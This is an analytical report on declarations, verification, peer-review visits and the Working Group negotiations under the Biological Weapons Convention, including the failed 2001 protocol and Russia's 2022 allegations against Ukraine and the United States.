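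The 5 percent is only an assumed starting chance. It would mean that nine or ten of today's 189 states parties are cheating, while the State Department alleges a current offensive program in only two. About 25 states are believed to have had such a program at some time in the past century, most of them briefly, according to UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023). With a starting chance of 1 percent, the declaration would lower it to 0.95 percent and the clean inspection to 0.51 percent, so the proportional gap between the two is about the same as with 5 percent.

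The result depends far more on how readily cheats lie. If only half of them dared to declare "defensive only", the declaration would bring the original 5 percent down to 2.7 percent, almost as good as the inspection. Anything that makes false declarations harder or riskier therefore makes honest ones more convincing.

### The difficulty of keeping up a lie

The best argument for unverified declarations is that governments have to keep false ones consistent from year to year. A government that declares a weapons laboratory as a veterinary institute must each year report staff numbers, budgets and research topics that fit its earlier declarations. If the institute's forty supposed veterinary scientists publish no papers about animals, or it buys equipment that no veterinarian needs, outsiders have a reason to ask questions.

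Other evidence for such comparisons is easier to find than it was in 1987. A presentation by UNIDIR (2023) lists scientific publications, patents, trade data and reports of disease outbreaks as open sources that can add to the declarations. National law is also public, so any government could have noticed the changes Russia did not declare by reading the Russian criminal code.

A written lie is also harder to excuse than an omission when it is discovered. A state that never described a laboratory can say that it misunderstood the form or thought the work too minor to mention. Confusion is a much weaker excuse for a state that has described the laboratory falsely, with figures, for ten years. Officials know this when they write the entry, and some may refuse to sign a false one.

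The argument that false declarations are hard to keep consistent is weakest for the least informative ones. A state can answer "nothing new to declare" every year without contradicting itself, whatever happens in its laboratories. A state that leaves out a site doesn't need a cover story for it. If the State Department is right, China has left a past weapons program off Form F since the form came into use in 1992, and had only to repeat the previous year's answer. The argument also assumes that somebody compares the declarations, which few governments do.

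The Soviet case also counts against the exchange of declarations. The Soviet Union took part for five years without revealing its biological weapons program, and defectors and a change of government did more to expose the program than analysis of the forms did. Secrecy within the program helped conceal it. Most of the thousands of people involved knew only their own part, so the state did not need them all to lie consistently.

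The same pressure works better on a detailed declaration. A false declaration as detailed as Germany's for its Munich institute would be hard to maintain. This matters most for governments that run large defense programs but are not hiding weapons. Filippa Lentzos, in the BioWeapons Prevention Project's 2011 discussion, suggested that the more likely worry by then was that states with growing civil biodefense programs might interpret the treaty too creatively. A government in that position can answer a suspicious neighbor with ten years of budgets and staff lists that match its scientists' published work, but it must have built that record before the accusation.

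## Verification: what it would add and why the treaty has none

A government reading another state's declaration sees only what that state chose to disclose. Verification adds evidence that the state did not select, which inspectors gather under rules agreed beforehand. At a declared vaccine institute, they could walk through the laboratories, interview staff and compare purchase records with the amount of vaccine produced. If the records showed far more growth medium than the vaccine required, a discrepancy that readers of the declaration alone would not see, inspectors could ask where the rest had gone.

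An analyst who reads declarations carefully can establish that a state has committed itself to an account, and whether that account agrees with earlier years and with public sources. Inspectors can also establish whether the account matches the facility. Neither can prove that the country has no secret laboratory elsewhere, and even a thorough visit may not settle the purpose of dual-use work. Much of the argument about biological verification is over how much inspections are worth given these limits.

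### The VEREX study

In 1991, the Third Review Conference expanded the declarations and set up a group of government experts to study verification. Diplomats called it VEREX, short for "verification experts". Ambassador Tibor Tóth of Hungary chaired its four sessions in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993.

The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) reproduces the group's mandate, which was to find measures that could determine whether a state was developing, making or keeping biological agents without a peaceful justification, or weapons to deliver them. The experts were to consider only the science and technology. They did not have to design a complete system or decide what governments would accept.

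They examined 21 measures. Twelve could be done away from the site, including declarations, surveillance of scientific publications, data on trade in relevant goods, and observation by satellite or aircraft. The other nine required access. Inspectors might interview staff, look around, identify key equipment, audit records, take samples or examine workers medically. They might also leave instruments or personnel behind for continuous monitoring.

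The experts assessed what information each measure would and would not provide, how well it could distinguish prohibited from permitted work, and how well it could resolve doubts about compliance. They also considered the equipment and staff it would need, its financial, legal and safety implications, and its effects on research and industry, including on the protection of trade secrets.

Judged by these criteria, every measure had weaknesses. A satellite can photograph a new building but not the microbes growing inside it. A laboratory test can identify anthrax, but an inspector would expect to find it at an institute that works on anthrax vaccines. An audit might show that the institute had grown much more anthrax than its trials used, but only if the records were accurate.

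The experts therefore also considered five example combinations, one of which joined declarations, information sharing between governments, satellite surveillance and visual inspection. They found that combined measures could sometimes achieve more than the same measures would separately, and declarations were the measure they most often suggested combining with others. Inspectors can check what they find against a declaration, and officials who expect a visit have a reason to fill in the declaration carefully.

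The group concluded by consensus that no single measure could reliably distinguish lawful from unlawful activity, but that some measures would help strengthen the treaty. The experts also recorded concerns about cost, commercial and national security secrets, and the technical difficulty of identifying biological agents.

They noted that many of the measures would first require agreed lists of agents, which would be hard to draw up. Article I deliberately has no such list, but negotiators could still use one to decide which laboratories had to report, as long as it did not narrow the ban.

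### How the draft protocol would have checked declarations

States parties took up the report at a Special Conference in 1994. It was their first opportunity to combine the experts' technical findings with political considerations, according to the BWC Special Conference's *Non-Paper of the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole*. The conference created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate proposals that could go into a legally binding instrument. The mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) quote, called for measures that would cover all relevant facilities and be reliable and cost effective, but as non-intrusive as possible. These aims conflicted, because inspectors usually learn more when they have more access.

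Tóth again chaired the negotiations, which began in 1995 and regularly involved about 55 states. By early 2001 the working draft had grown to 343 pages and was full of brackets around disputed wording. That spring Tóth replaced it with a 218-page compromise, the "composite text", which would have added a protocol to the treaty and set up an international organization to carry it out.

The draft protocol would have legally required every state that joined it to declare its biodefense activities, along with facilities in several other categories, such as those working with listed agents. The organization's staff would have had a mandate to read these declarations.

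The staff would then have made "transparency visits", as the draft called them, to a random sample of the declared facilities. Because the selection was random, a visit would not have implied suspicion, and a laboratory director would have known that visitors might come in any year. The host could have protected information unrelated to the treaty, for instance by covering equipment or keeping visitors out of certain rooms.

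The draft also included a procedure for clarifying doubtful declarations. States could have raised a question in writing, then held consultations and, if the other state agreed, arranged a visit. A short written reply could have settled a question like the one Germany's 2011 declaration raised about Ebola and Marburg work in Munich.

A state with more serious suspicions could have requested an investigation of a facility, declared or not, or of an outbreak it suspected was deliberate. A council of member states would have handled the request, which would have given some protection against frivolous accusations. Without investigations, a government could have avoided every check by putting its weapons laboratory at an undeclared site.

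Together these procedures would have made two common ways of cheating riskier. If a government hid weapons work inside a declared vaccine institute, visitors might have noticed that the equipment did not suit the declared research. If it left the institute out of its declaration, the omission could have violated the protocol, and another state could have requested an investigation. The draft's supporters wanted a government considering a weapons program to be less sure of keeping it secret, which did not require inspectors to find every violation.

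### The American objections and the replies

When the final session opened in July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states endorsed the composite text as the basis for a decision, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*. On 25 July Ambassador Donald Mahley announced that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. In his speech, published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he argued mainly that the protocol would not catch cheats, would endanger biodefense secrets, and would expose commercial secrets. He concluded that its risks outweighed its benefits.

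**It would not catch cheats.** Mahley said that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of facilities that might be relevant to the treaty. They opened, closed and moved too often for any inventory to stay complete. Negotiators had taken the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model, but chemical weapons materials come from a limited number of plants with recognizable equipment, whereas almost any sizable biological facility could be diverted to weapons work. States would therefore declare an almost arbitrary selection of facilities, and staff would visit only a sample of those. Most visits would also be to countries unlikely to be developing weapons.

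Suppose a country had 1,000 relevant facilities, declared 100 of them and received five random visits a year to the declared ones. Each declared facility would have a 5 percent chance of a visit in any one year and about a 40 percent chance of at least one in ten years. The 900 undeclared facilities would have no chance of a random visit, so a government that planned to cheat would prefer to use one of them.

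Random visits, however, were only one part of the draft. They would have made it harder to hide a weapons program in a large, well-equipped declared facility, and investigations would have covered the other sites. Moving a program out of a declared institute also costs money, takes scientists away from their usual jobs and creates suspicious purchases and construction. These obstacles would matter more to a government planning a large arsenal than to one with a dozen scientists in a rented building. Mahley's objection is therefore strong for small secret programs, but less convincing as a reason to have no checks on large ones.

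A sound comparison would also have included the existing system, in which staff made no visits. Visiting many laboratories that have done nothing wrong is a poor use of inspectors' time, but visiting only distrusted countries would have made every visit an accusation, and those countries would probably have refused to join a protocol on those terms.

**The protocol would endanger biodefense secrets.** The United States had the largest biodefense program that any participant had described, so it had the most to lose from disclosure. Mahley argued that if the protocol exempted much biodefense work, a cheat could hide a weapons program among the legitimately undeclared facilities, but if it covered all such work, states would have to reveal sensitive information about their defenses.

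Supporters could reply that a state can let visitors into a laboratory, just as it can declare one, without revealing how well the country's defenses work. Mahley acknowledged that the draft included several protections the United States had demanded. An article published by the Arms Control Association before the rejection called the draft "generous to the United States" on every point the US government considered critical.

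This reply is more convincing for ordinary laboratories than for secret threat assessments. About six weeks after Mahley's speech, the *New York Times* revealed the three American projects, which included a model of a Soviet germ bomb. A declaration or visit might well have exposed information that the CIA wanted to protect, but other governments also had good reason to ask about these projects. The United States chose secrecy when it refused the protocol.

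**Verification would expose commercial secrets.** Companies wanted to protect information about their markets and costs as well as their recipes. According to Mahley, a plant's total capacity could reveal the size of its market, and the arrangement of its equipment could reveal how it kept costs down. A company might have to cover or close off so much of the plant that it looked guilty. Competitors and hostile governments could then spread false allegations, which the company could refute only by revealing the information it was protecting.

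Trial inspections are the best evidence against this premise. During VEREX, the Netherlands and Canada jointly held one at a large vaccine facility, and the United Kingdom held one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The three countries told the other delegations that the access they gave had not compromised commercial confidentiality.

These trials show that inspectors can enter at least some sensitive plants without taking trade secrets away. They are weaker evidence about how a company would fare with inspectors from a rival country. There were only two trials, and friendly governments arranged them and reported their own findings. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts concluded that protecting commercial information needed more work. The trials also leave open whether inspectors would have noticed a violation, because visiting a plant that follows the rules mainly shows how much inspection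 burdens it.

Mahley's premises are also somewhat in tension. He argued that a visit would have almost no chance of finding anything useful at a guilty facility but could reveal valuable secrets at an innocent one. Both could be true, because a brief look at the equipment may be enough for a competitor to estimate costs but not for an inspector to judge intentions. But capacity and layout also help show whether a plant does what its owner claims, so if visitors could learn enough about them to harm a company, they could probably learn something relevant to the treaty.

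Other American diplomats disagreed. James Leonard, who had led the US delegation that negotiated the original treaty, told Congress two weeks before Mahley's speech that the protocol was imperfect but would improve American security.

The US decision ended the negotiations, but they might have failed anyway. Some countries were still demanding that export controls on biological equipment and materials end once the protocol took effect, which the United States and its allies were unlikely to accept. Governments that supported Tóth's text as a basis for a decision were not necessarily ready to sign it. *A Turning Point to Nowhere* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that the Ad Hoc Group ended its work on 18 August without agreeing even on a report of its final session.

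### The dispute over feasibility

Many governments still want legally binding verification. India told the Security Council in November 2022 that states should negotiate a protocol with an "effective, universal and non-discriminatory verification mechanism". Brazil called for a return to negotiations on a binding protocol, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022). China and Russia had made a similar call in a joint statement in February 2022. Compliance and verification are among the seven topics in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

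Those who consider verification feasible generally argue for combining several checks, because a government hiding a weapons program would have to make its buildings, records, staff interviews, purchases and publications all fit the same false account. They accept that a satellite photograph, a declaration or a single visit proves little by itself. Supporters also point out that investigators have more to work with than in 1993, because genetic sequencing is far cheaper and much more trade and scientific information is online.

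Skeptics reply that biology has also made concealment easier. Useful equipment is widely available, a small team can do significant work, and a laboratory can destroy a culture and grow more later from a tiny sample. If inspectors correctly report that they found nothing unlawful, other governments may become less watchful than they should be. Inspectors can demand more access to reduce this risk, but they may then learn more legitimate secrets.

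Much of the disagreement over verification comes from different standards of success. The skeptics are probably right that verification is not feasible if it must give high confidence that no state has even a small secret program, but the case for it is much stronger if it only needs to make cheating harder and give honest states a better way to answer suspicions. As the invented example in the previous section showed, other governments can learn more from even a mediocre inspection than from a bare denial. An inspectorate would still need a careful way to resolve false alarms before anyone announced a violation.

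Better trials could narrow the disagreement. Inspectors could visit several laboratories without being told at which ones the staff were simulating a concealed violation. The organizers could then count missed violations, false alarms and exposed secrets. Such trials could not reproduce everything a determined government might do, but the results would bear directly on Mahley's first premise, which the early trials at cooperative plants did little to test.

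A government's support for verification is not a reliable sign that it has nothing to hide. Russia calls for a verification protocol, while the United States accuses Russia of running an offensive program. A government may sincerely want inspections, or it may support them because it expects others to block them. Its support would be better evidence if it had to admit inspectors to its own military laboratories.

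### Consultation and complaint

Without a protocol, a state that doubts another's declaration can start with a private inquiry or consultation under Article V. If that fails, it can request a formal consultative meeting, a procedure that Review Conferences developed between 1980 and 1991. The meeting can hear both sides, but it needs consensus to reach a conclusion, so both the accused state and its accuser have to agree.

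The legal scholar Jozef Goldblat argued in 1972 that direct consultation is weak because friendly countries do not need such a procedure and hostile countries will not cooperate enough to make it work. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, finds that both formal meetings held so far support Goldblat's view.

Cuba requested the first Article V meeting in June 1997. An insect pest, *Thrips palmi*, had appeared on the island, and Cuba suspected that an American anti-narcotics fumigation aircraft had released it during an authorized overflight in October 1996. Cuba asked the United States for an explanation that December, rejected the answer and raised the matter at the UN before requesting the meeting. It took place over three days in August 1997, and twelve states later submitted observations.

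The British chairman reported in December that states could not reach a definitive conclusion, partly because of the "technical complexity of the subject" and the passage of time. Cuba had wanted an investigation, but the United States opposed one. Zanders points out that the United States could have sought independent DNA analysis to help trace the insects' origin but did not. The meeting let Cuba make its case and the United States reply, but it gave no one else a way to establish the facts.

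Russia requested the second meeting in 2022, four months after invading Ukraine. It had already taken its accusations to the Security Council three times. On 13 June it sent the United States a set of questions with a ten-day deadline. The United States replied that some attached documents were unreadable, asked for legible copies, and promised an answer within 30 days of receiving them. Russia refused and requested the formal meeting on 29 June.

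Eighty-nine states parties, fewer than half of the membership, attended the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting, whose main sessions ran from 5 to 9 September 2022. The meeting's *Final report* (2022) records that Ukraine and the United States responded to Russia's presentation, that 42 states parties made statements, and that they reached no consensus on the outcome.

In *Biological weapon allegations*, Lentzos found from the available documents that only Russia explicitly alleged a violation. Eight states supported Russia's use of the procedure or thought that questions remained, while 42 rejected the allegations. Another 12 supported the treaty and the consultation process without taking a side, and 25 took no public position. Most of the eight did little more than defend Russia's right to ask questions, though they could easily be mistaken for allies in its accusation against the United States.

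Russia had apparently reached its conclusion before hearing the replies. The United States later complained that on the first day the Russian delegation was already circulating a draft statement that Ukraine and the United States had failed to answer. Zanders adds that Russia kept raising new issues while the two countries were responding to the original ones.

The remaining option was a complaint to the Security Council under Article VI. Russia submitted one on 24 October 2022, the first in the treaty's history. Its draft resolution proposed a commission of the Council's 15 members, including Russia and the United States but not Ukraine. The commission would have had until 30 November to report. At the vote on 2 November, Mexico called this timetable unrealistic, and Norway objected that the complaining state had written the terms of the investigation.

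| Vote on 2 November 2022 | Council members |
|---|---|
| For (2) | China, Russia |
| Against (3) | France, United Kingdom, United States |
| Abstaining (10) | Albania, Brazil, Gabon, Ghana, India, Ireland, Kenya, Mexico, Norway, United Arab Emirates |

A resolution needs at least nine votes in favor, so the abstentions alone were enough to defeat this one. Several abstaining countries said Russia had not supplied adequate evidence. Others also worried about setting a bad precedent, since the treaty does not explain how an investigation should work.

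The result in this case was reasonable, but the procedure would also handle a well-founded complaint poorly. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a substantive resolution to protect itself or an ally. If a country complained that Russia was hiding a weapons laboratory, Russia could block the investigation. Even if a resolution passed, the UN would have to create an investigating team almost from nothing, because its disarmament office has neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. A separate UN mechanism allows the Secretary-General to investigate alleged use of biological weapons, but it does not cover suspicions about what a laboratory is developing.

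### Declarations and the accusations against Ukraine

Russia's case drew directly on the annual declarations. The Russian Federation's *Questions to the United States regarding compliance* (2022) complained that American declarations left out biological projects abroad and their funding. It then argued that American secrecy and failure to answer Russian complaints confirmed Russia's suspicions. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) was still citing the omission in December 2024.

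The omission justified a question, but it was weak evidence of a violation. Since the early 1990s the United States had paid for work in former Soviet countries to secure dangerous pathogens and employ scientists who might otherwise sell their skills. It described this cooperation in reports on Article X, which covers peaceful exchange. American officials probably did not regard it as part of the national biodefense program, and the form is unclear about laboratories that one state funds and another runs. Russia ignored these explanations and treated the omission from one set of documents as proof of concealment.

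Russia's other evidence had similar weaknesses. Russia pointed to 422 storage units of cholera and 32 of anthrax at an institute in Odesa, arguing that Ukraine had no recent mass outbreaks to justify them. But an institute that studies dangerous diseases may keep many strains for comparison, and Russia acknowledged that many tubes held the same strains. The number of tubes also does not show how much of a microbe they contain. Russia also cited an American patent for a drone that would release infected mosquitoes. A patent shows that someone described such a device, not that anyone built it in Ukraine or that a government ordered it.

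Many of the supposedly classified documents had been public for years, according to Zanders. Some were on the websites of the US embassy in Kyiv and of an international science center that funded research there. Ukrainian scientists had also destroyed pathogens after the invasion, following World Health Organization advice meant to prevent an accidental release, and Russia presented this as the destruction of evidence. Russia thus used information that would ordinarily reassure an honest reader to support an accusation.

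Ukraine's declarations were public and Russia's were not, according to *Allegations against the US and Ukraine* (2022), a briefing paper published for the consultation. When UN officials told the Security Council that they knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine, Russia replied that the officials were relying on Ukrainian declarations they could not verify. The UN did lack the power to verify them, but that did not make Russia's allegations any more likely to be true.

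The declarations and the UN statements probably helped persuade governments that had not taken a side. Zanders believes the UN's repeated statements strongly influenced Council members, although Russia's poor evidence and its conduct at the September meeting also counted against it. It is impossible to tell from the vote alone how much each of these mattered. Many countries already distrusted Russia because of the invasion, and some might have rejected its accusations even if Ukraine had never submitted a declaration.

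Keeping laboratories secret would have been a poor defense, because Russia could have presented an undeclared laboratory as a more serious discovery and Ukraine would have had no earlier public account to cite. A fuller American declaration of the overseas projects would have removed one of Russia's complaints, although Russia might then have cited the Pentagon's funding as an admission that the work was military. Openness could reduce the number of plausible accusations, but a hostile government could still reject an innocent explanation.

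An international inspectorate could have given other countries independent evidence, so they would not have had to choose between Ukraine's word and Russia's. If inspectors had visited the laboratories regularly before the war, they could have compared the captured documents with their own records. An investigation begun after the invasion would have been much harder. Investigators would have needed Ukraine's permission to enter the country and protection while working in a war zone, and they could not have relied on samples or papers from laboratories that Russian troops had controlled for months.

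Russia could also have rejected the inspectors' findings, as it rejected the other evidence. Mahley warned in 2001 that a protocol would encourage politically motivated allegations. In 2022 such allegations reached the Security Council without a protocol, and the accused countries had no independent inspection record to use in their defense.

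## Peer review, voluntary visits and reform of the forms

A government can let foreign experts into a laboratory without waiting for a verification protocol, and several have done so. It can also agree with other governments to improve the declaration forms or make better use of the answers. Either would cost less and reveal less than an inspectorate. The Working Group of the states parties has been discussing both since 2023.

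### Inviting other governments to look

France proposed a peer review system at the 2011 Review Conference and tested it in Paris in December 2013. French officials explained their laws, export controls and laboratory rules to experts from other states parties, who then questioned them. In 2015 Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg reviewed one another, first in writing and then through visits. Germany opened a military laboratory to foreign experts in 2016, Morocco hosted a review in 2017, and in 2018 Georgia opened to foreign experts a laboratory that Russia had accused of weapons work.

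Some of these exercises focused on national rules and others on a single site. Experts who review a country's laws may discover that a company can import anthrax without a license, but they will not learn what any particular laboratory does with anthrax.

The German visit was to the Bundeswehr Institute of Microbiology in Munich, the laboratory in UNODA's model declaration. Visitors to such a laboratory can see equipment that the declaration does not cover, such as fermenters and chambers for aerosol experiments. They can also ask a scientist how the institute studies Ebola without a level 4 laboratory and get an immediate answer, without exchanging diplomatic notes.

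In all of these exercises, the host government decided what to show and when. Critics object that such a visit cannot detect a violation, because no government would choose to open the laboratory where it was breaking the treaty. Suppose a country has 20 facilities that could support a weapons program, and one of them does. If the organizers drew a different facility by lot each year, they would have a 5 percent chance of reaching that one in the first year and a 50 percent chance within ten years. Visitors might still notice nothing there, but the government would have to worry about the visit.

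Advance notice further weakens voluntary visits, since staff can clear a room in a few days. Visitors may also be reluctant to embarrass a government that invited them.

Georgia's visit is a partial exception, because Russia had in effect chosen the site. For years Russia had accused the United States of secret military work at the Lugar Center, a public-health laboratory in Tbilisi built with American money. In November 2018, experts from more than a dozen countries toured the center, examined documents and interviewed staff, and they reported nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes. Georgia had still chosen the date, so a skeptic could say that someone had removed the evidence beforehand. Russia declined an invitation to take part and kept making the accusation. For governments that had not taken a side, the visitors' report was better evidence than Georgia's own denial, though much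 weaker than a surprise inspection would have been.

Delegations remained divided over peer review at the BWC Working Group's meeting in August 2025, according to CBW Events. Even governments that favor inspections have reason to be wary, because opponents of a binding system could cite voluntary visits as proof that it is unnecessary. The Working Group's draft report of October 2025 tries to address this concern by stating that voluntary measures "are not a substitute for verification", though they could provide useful input to discussions about it. Under that draft, the Implementation Support Unit (ISU) would run a platform where states could record what they had learned from such exercises. States that organized visits would pay for them, which would tend to favor wealthy hosts.

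States would learn more from visits if hosts tested whether visitors could detect a violation. Without such tests, states mostly learn that cooperative laboratories can host visitors. A government could, for example, hide signs of a mock violation in one of three laboratories and see whether the visitors found them. The October 2025 draft encourages states to try out verification measures with industry and report the results, but it does not call for this kind of test.

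### Making the forms more useful

The simplest reform is Japan's step-by-step approach to first declarations. The October 2025 draft would encourage this as "an interim measure", with complete declarations to follow "as soon as feasible". The draft sets no deadline for complete declarations, so a state could submit the form on legislation every year and never submit the one on biodefense.

A state should probably still get credit for a partial declaration, because finding the right official in one ministry makes it easier to find the next. But the published statistics should distinguish states that submit one form from states that submit six. The draft would have the ISU compile "factual information on CBM submissions" to help states identify trends and needs, within its existing mandate. That would seem to cover a table of who submitted which forms, but not a note that one country's figures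 contradict its scientists' publications.

Another reform would have states report less about floor space and more about research. Visitors can measure floor area and analysts can compare it from year to year, but the most worrying changes in a laboratory may not require more space. According to CBW Events, the Working Group's chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened a session in August 2026 by pointing to recent reports that researchers had used artificial intelligence to design viruses not previously seen in nature. A defense laboratory could start such work in rooms it had declared years earlier without changing its reported floor area.

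A better form might ask whether scientists are altering pathogens to make them spread more easily or resist drugs, whether they expose animals to aerosols, and how large their fermenters are. These questions are closer to other governments' concerns, but the answers would be more sensitive. A laboratory that reports testing drug-resistant plague may reveal which treatment its government doubts. Yes-or-no answers would reveal less, and they would be harder to make vague than a written description.

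More states could also publish parts of their declarations. Belgium and the United States already prepare two versions, one of them public, but it would be simpler if the ISU let states choose on the electronic platform whether to publish each form. A country's laws and its policy on scientific publication are usually public already. If only the biodefense form were closed, readers could at least see which form the government had withheld.

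Publication would also help with translation, because the platform's machine translation, as the ISU first announced it, worked only on public declarations. Machine translation is good enough for a reader in Lesotho to learn roughly what a Chinese laboratory studies, and it would cost far less than human translators, but it should not be the basis for an accusation. The United Nations' automatic transcript of the meeting on 21 August 2026 shows a diplomat discussing proposals for "CDMs" when the subject was CBMs. A similar error in translating a list of microbes, or a missing "not", could make an ordinary declaration look alarming. Readers who find something odd should check the original before they ask about it.

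States currently have no easy way to ask about unclear entries in each other's declarations. A government can write to another government at any time, or use the consultations under Article V, but both can look like the start of a dispute. A less confrontational procedure would let states send short factual questions through the ISU, which would forward them without comment and attach the replies to the declaration. A one-sentence reply from Germany would have clarified its ambiguous "5.179 €" for every later reader.

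The procedure would need some protection against abuse. A state could harass a rival every year with questions like those Russia sent the United States in 2022, which came with a ten-day deadline. Limiting the number of questions and allowing a reasonable time to reply would help. Making questions routine would also help, because officials would have no reason to take a question as an insult if every declaration received two or three.

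### Russia's proposal on military laboratories abroad

Russia wants states to declare the military biological work they do in other countries because, it says, the existing forms miss this work. The claim has some basis, since a laboratory that one country's army pays for and the host government runs may appear in neither country's declaration of biodefense work.

Governments that rejected Russia's accusations against Ukraine and the United States have good reason to suspect the proposal, because it describes almost exactly the kind of project that Russia cited in 2022. They could reasonably see it as an attempt to write the accusation into the forms. If a country then declared a laboratory under the heading of military work abroad, Russia could quote the declaration to support its accusations, and if the country declared nothing, Russia could accuse it of hiding the laboratory.

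The word "military" also affects countries unequally. The Pentagon paid for much of the American work to secure pathogens in the former Soviet Union, although many of the laboratories were civilian. A country that funded the same work through its health ministry would have nothing to report. Reporting under Russia's proposal would therefore show who funds a laboratory, which is useful but a poor guide to the laboratory's purpose.

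A fairer version would have both the funding state and the host report any foreign support for work with dangerous pathogens, whichever ministry it came from. The October 2025 draft had a similar provision, under which states would declare, "where applicable", their participation in international assistance and cooperation projects. American support for Ukrainian laboratories would fit under that heading without being called military. The provision would not have settled Russia's complaint, since a state could describe a project too briefly to show the defense ministry's role.

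### The cost of asking for more

Every added question gives some official more work, and governments took decades to reach the present level of participation. Training since 2022 has brought in many newcomers who know only the current forms. If the forms changed, many of them would have to learn the process again, and comparisons with earlier years would be harder.

Some new questions would burden states much more than others. Between 1992 and 2003, no more than 21 states declared a biodefense program in any one year. If that is still roughly the number, a longer biodefense form would mean more work for fewer than one in five of the 113 states that submitted declarations in 2024. The rest would tick the same box as before. Requiring an entry for every level 3 laboratory would create far more work, because many poor countries have such laboratories for tuberculosis and would have to track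 down the details of each one.

States with large programs usually have enough staff to answer more questions, but they may not want to. Training will not persuade a government to answer a question it considers too revealing, and the government could leave that part of the form blank without breaking any law. Other states would at least see the blank. If a rich country answered everything except a question about aerosol chambers, they would know what to ask about next.

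It would therefore make sense to ask more of states with biodefense programs and to keep the cover sheet short for everyone else. The draft's plan to review the forms once in each five-year cycle would also be easier on officials than frequent small changes. States might still resist. Those with the most to declare would gain the least from such a reform, and any of them could block it because Review Conferences decide by consensus.

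### What the Working Group has negotiated

The 2022 Review Conference created the Working Group to break a deadlock dating from the failure of the protocol talks in 2001. The group was to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures" on seven subjects, including the declarations and verification. The conference gave it 15 working days a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible.

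When the December 2025 session closed, delegations had agreed on about half of the draft report, according to CBW Events, and they added a session in February 2026. The Chair highlights passages in green if delegations have accepted them in a formal meeting, and in yellow if they have accepted them only in informal talks. Even the green text is provisional, because delegations accepted it *ad referendum*, which here means that no government has to stand by any part of the report if the whole fails.

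The October 2025 draft had the most detailed published plans for the declarations.

| Problem | Remedy in the October 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Officials struggle with a first declaration | Regular training, step-by-step submissions, and an informal network of experts whom states would nominate and pay for |
| Voluntary donations pay for most of the help | Training that also draws on the contributions states must make to the treaty's budget |
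| The forms leave out foreign cooperation | States would report their part in international assistance and cooperation projects |
| Few people use the answers | A better electronic platform and factual summaries by the ISU |
| The forms are out of date | A review starting at the Tenth Review Conference, then one every five years |
| The ISU is small | Three new posts, for a total of seven |

Most of these remedies would make it easier to submit a declaration. None would give the ISU authority to question one.

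Negotiators have since rewritten the passage on changing the forms. In February 2026 they disagreed about whether to list the proposals that states had already made, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026). Some delegations strongly opposed a similar list for voluntary transparency measures, and others replied that the report should list proposals on both subjects or on neither. The choice mattered because a list would have given Russia's proposal on overseas laboratories, or other states' proposals on peer review, a place on the agenda of the next Review Conference.

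The disagreement was still unresolved when the group met again on 17 August. Russia pressed for wording under which states would consider proposals already made, including its own. After two days, Meyer split delegates into small groups, and a Peruvian diplomat took charge of the text on declarations. According to the United Nations' *5th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript, Meyer told delegates that progress of about 2 percent in two days was unacceptable.

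Peru presented a compromise on the last day, 21 August. The Peruvian facilitator showed the text on a screen instead of reading it aloud, so the public transcript contains only a description of it. The first part kept language that delegations had already accepted and added a reference to a proposal for the declarations. The second combined several ideas from that week's talks, and the third dealt with voluntary transparency measures. The text therefore covered both sets of proposals, which was the issue in the February dispute.

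The United States and Iran both asked for more time. When the meeting resumed that afternoon, Australia also hesitated. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that, as a small delegation, it had not been able to follow all the groups at once and was seeing the text for the first time. Australia later sent word that it could accept the paragraph, and Meyer declared it agreed, which completed the section on declarations. The agreement does not adopt a new form or oblige any state to declare its military laboratories abroad. Changing the forms would need a further decision by the states parties.

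### Future talks on verification

The Working Group will not design a verification system. According to CBW Events, there was a clear consensus in February 2026 that the next Review Conference should set up another working group, open to every state party, to design one.

Under the October 2025 draft, the new group would consider checks at laboratories and from a distance, ways to investigate suspected violations, and whether the treaty needs its own organization. It would also consider compulsory declarations that fit with the existing ones. If states adopted these without merging the two systems, they might have to declare the same laboratory twice, once under the existing political commitment and again under the new legal duty.

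The draft proposed a report to the Eleventh Review Conference and 20 days of meetings a year, though the number of days was still in brackets. CBW Events expects that conference in 2032. States could call a special conference sooner, but they are unlikely to have inspectors before the 2030s even if everything goes well.

Much of the argument has been over what the new group may discuss. In February the United States wanted it to concentrate on Article I, the ban itself, and Article II, which requires states to destroy any weapons they have or convert them to peaceful purposes. Many delegations objected. Some wanted verification to cover the whole treaty, including the promise of scientific cooperation in Article X, so that a country refused an export of laboratory equipment could complain about that too. Others pointed out that other articles also contain prohibitions. On a narrow view, the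 American position has some logic, because inspectors can count fermenters more easily than they can judge whether a rich country has cooperated enough.

Delegations also disputed the phrase "possible legally-binding measures", which comes from the 2022 mandate. Its drafters chose the wording to avoid deciding in advance whether measures should be legally binding. Some delegations complain that it is too weak, since they believe that no voluntary system can verify anything. The United States had the opposite concern. According to the United Nations transcript of 17 August, its delegate named the legally binding aspect as a particular worry and asked to keep the whole paragraph open.

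The Dutch diplomat leading the small group on verification found a partial way around the dispute. Delegations accepted three short items that follow the wording of Article I: prohibited activities; agents and toxins, including their quantities; and equipment and means of delivery. The new group could discuss all three without first settling how inspectors would check them. The current declarations do not cover quantities.

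Iran's objections concerned cooperation more than laboratories. On the first day, it refused to lock in a paragraph on scientific cooperation because it wanted to see the rest of the package. On the last day, the United States objected to a mention of Article X in a passage about export rules, arguing that naming it without the articles on preventing the spread of weapons and helping victims of an attack would unbalance the text. Iran then insisted on keeping the mention. Russia made a broader reservation, that its consent to green passages would be valid only if delegations settled the remaining ones in a way it could accept.

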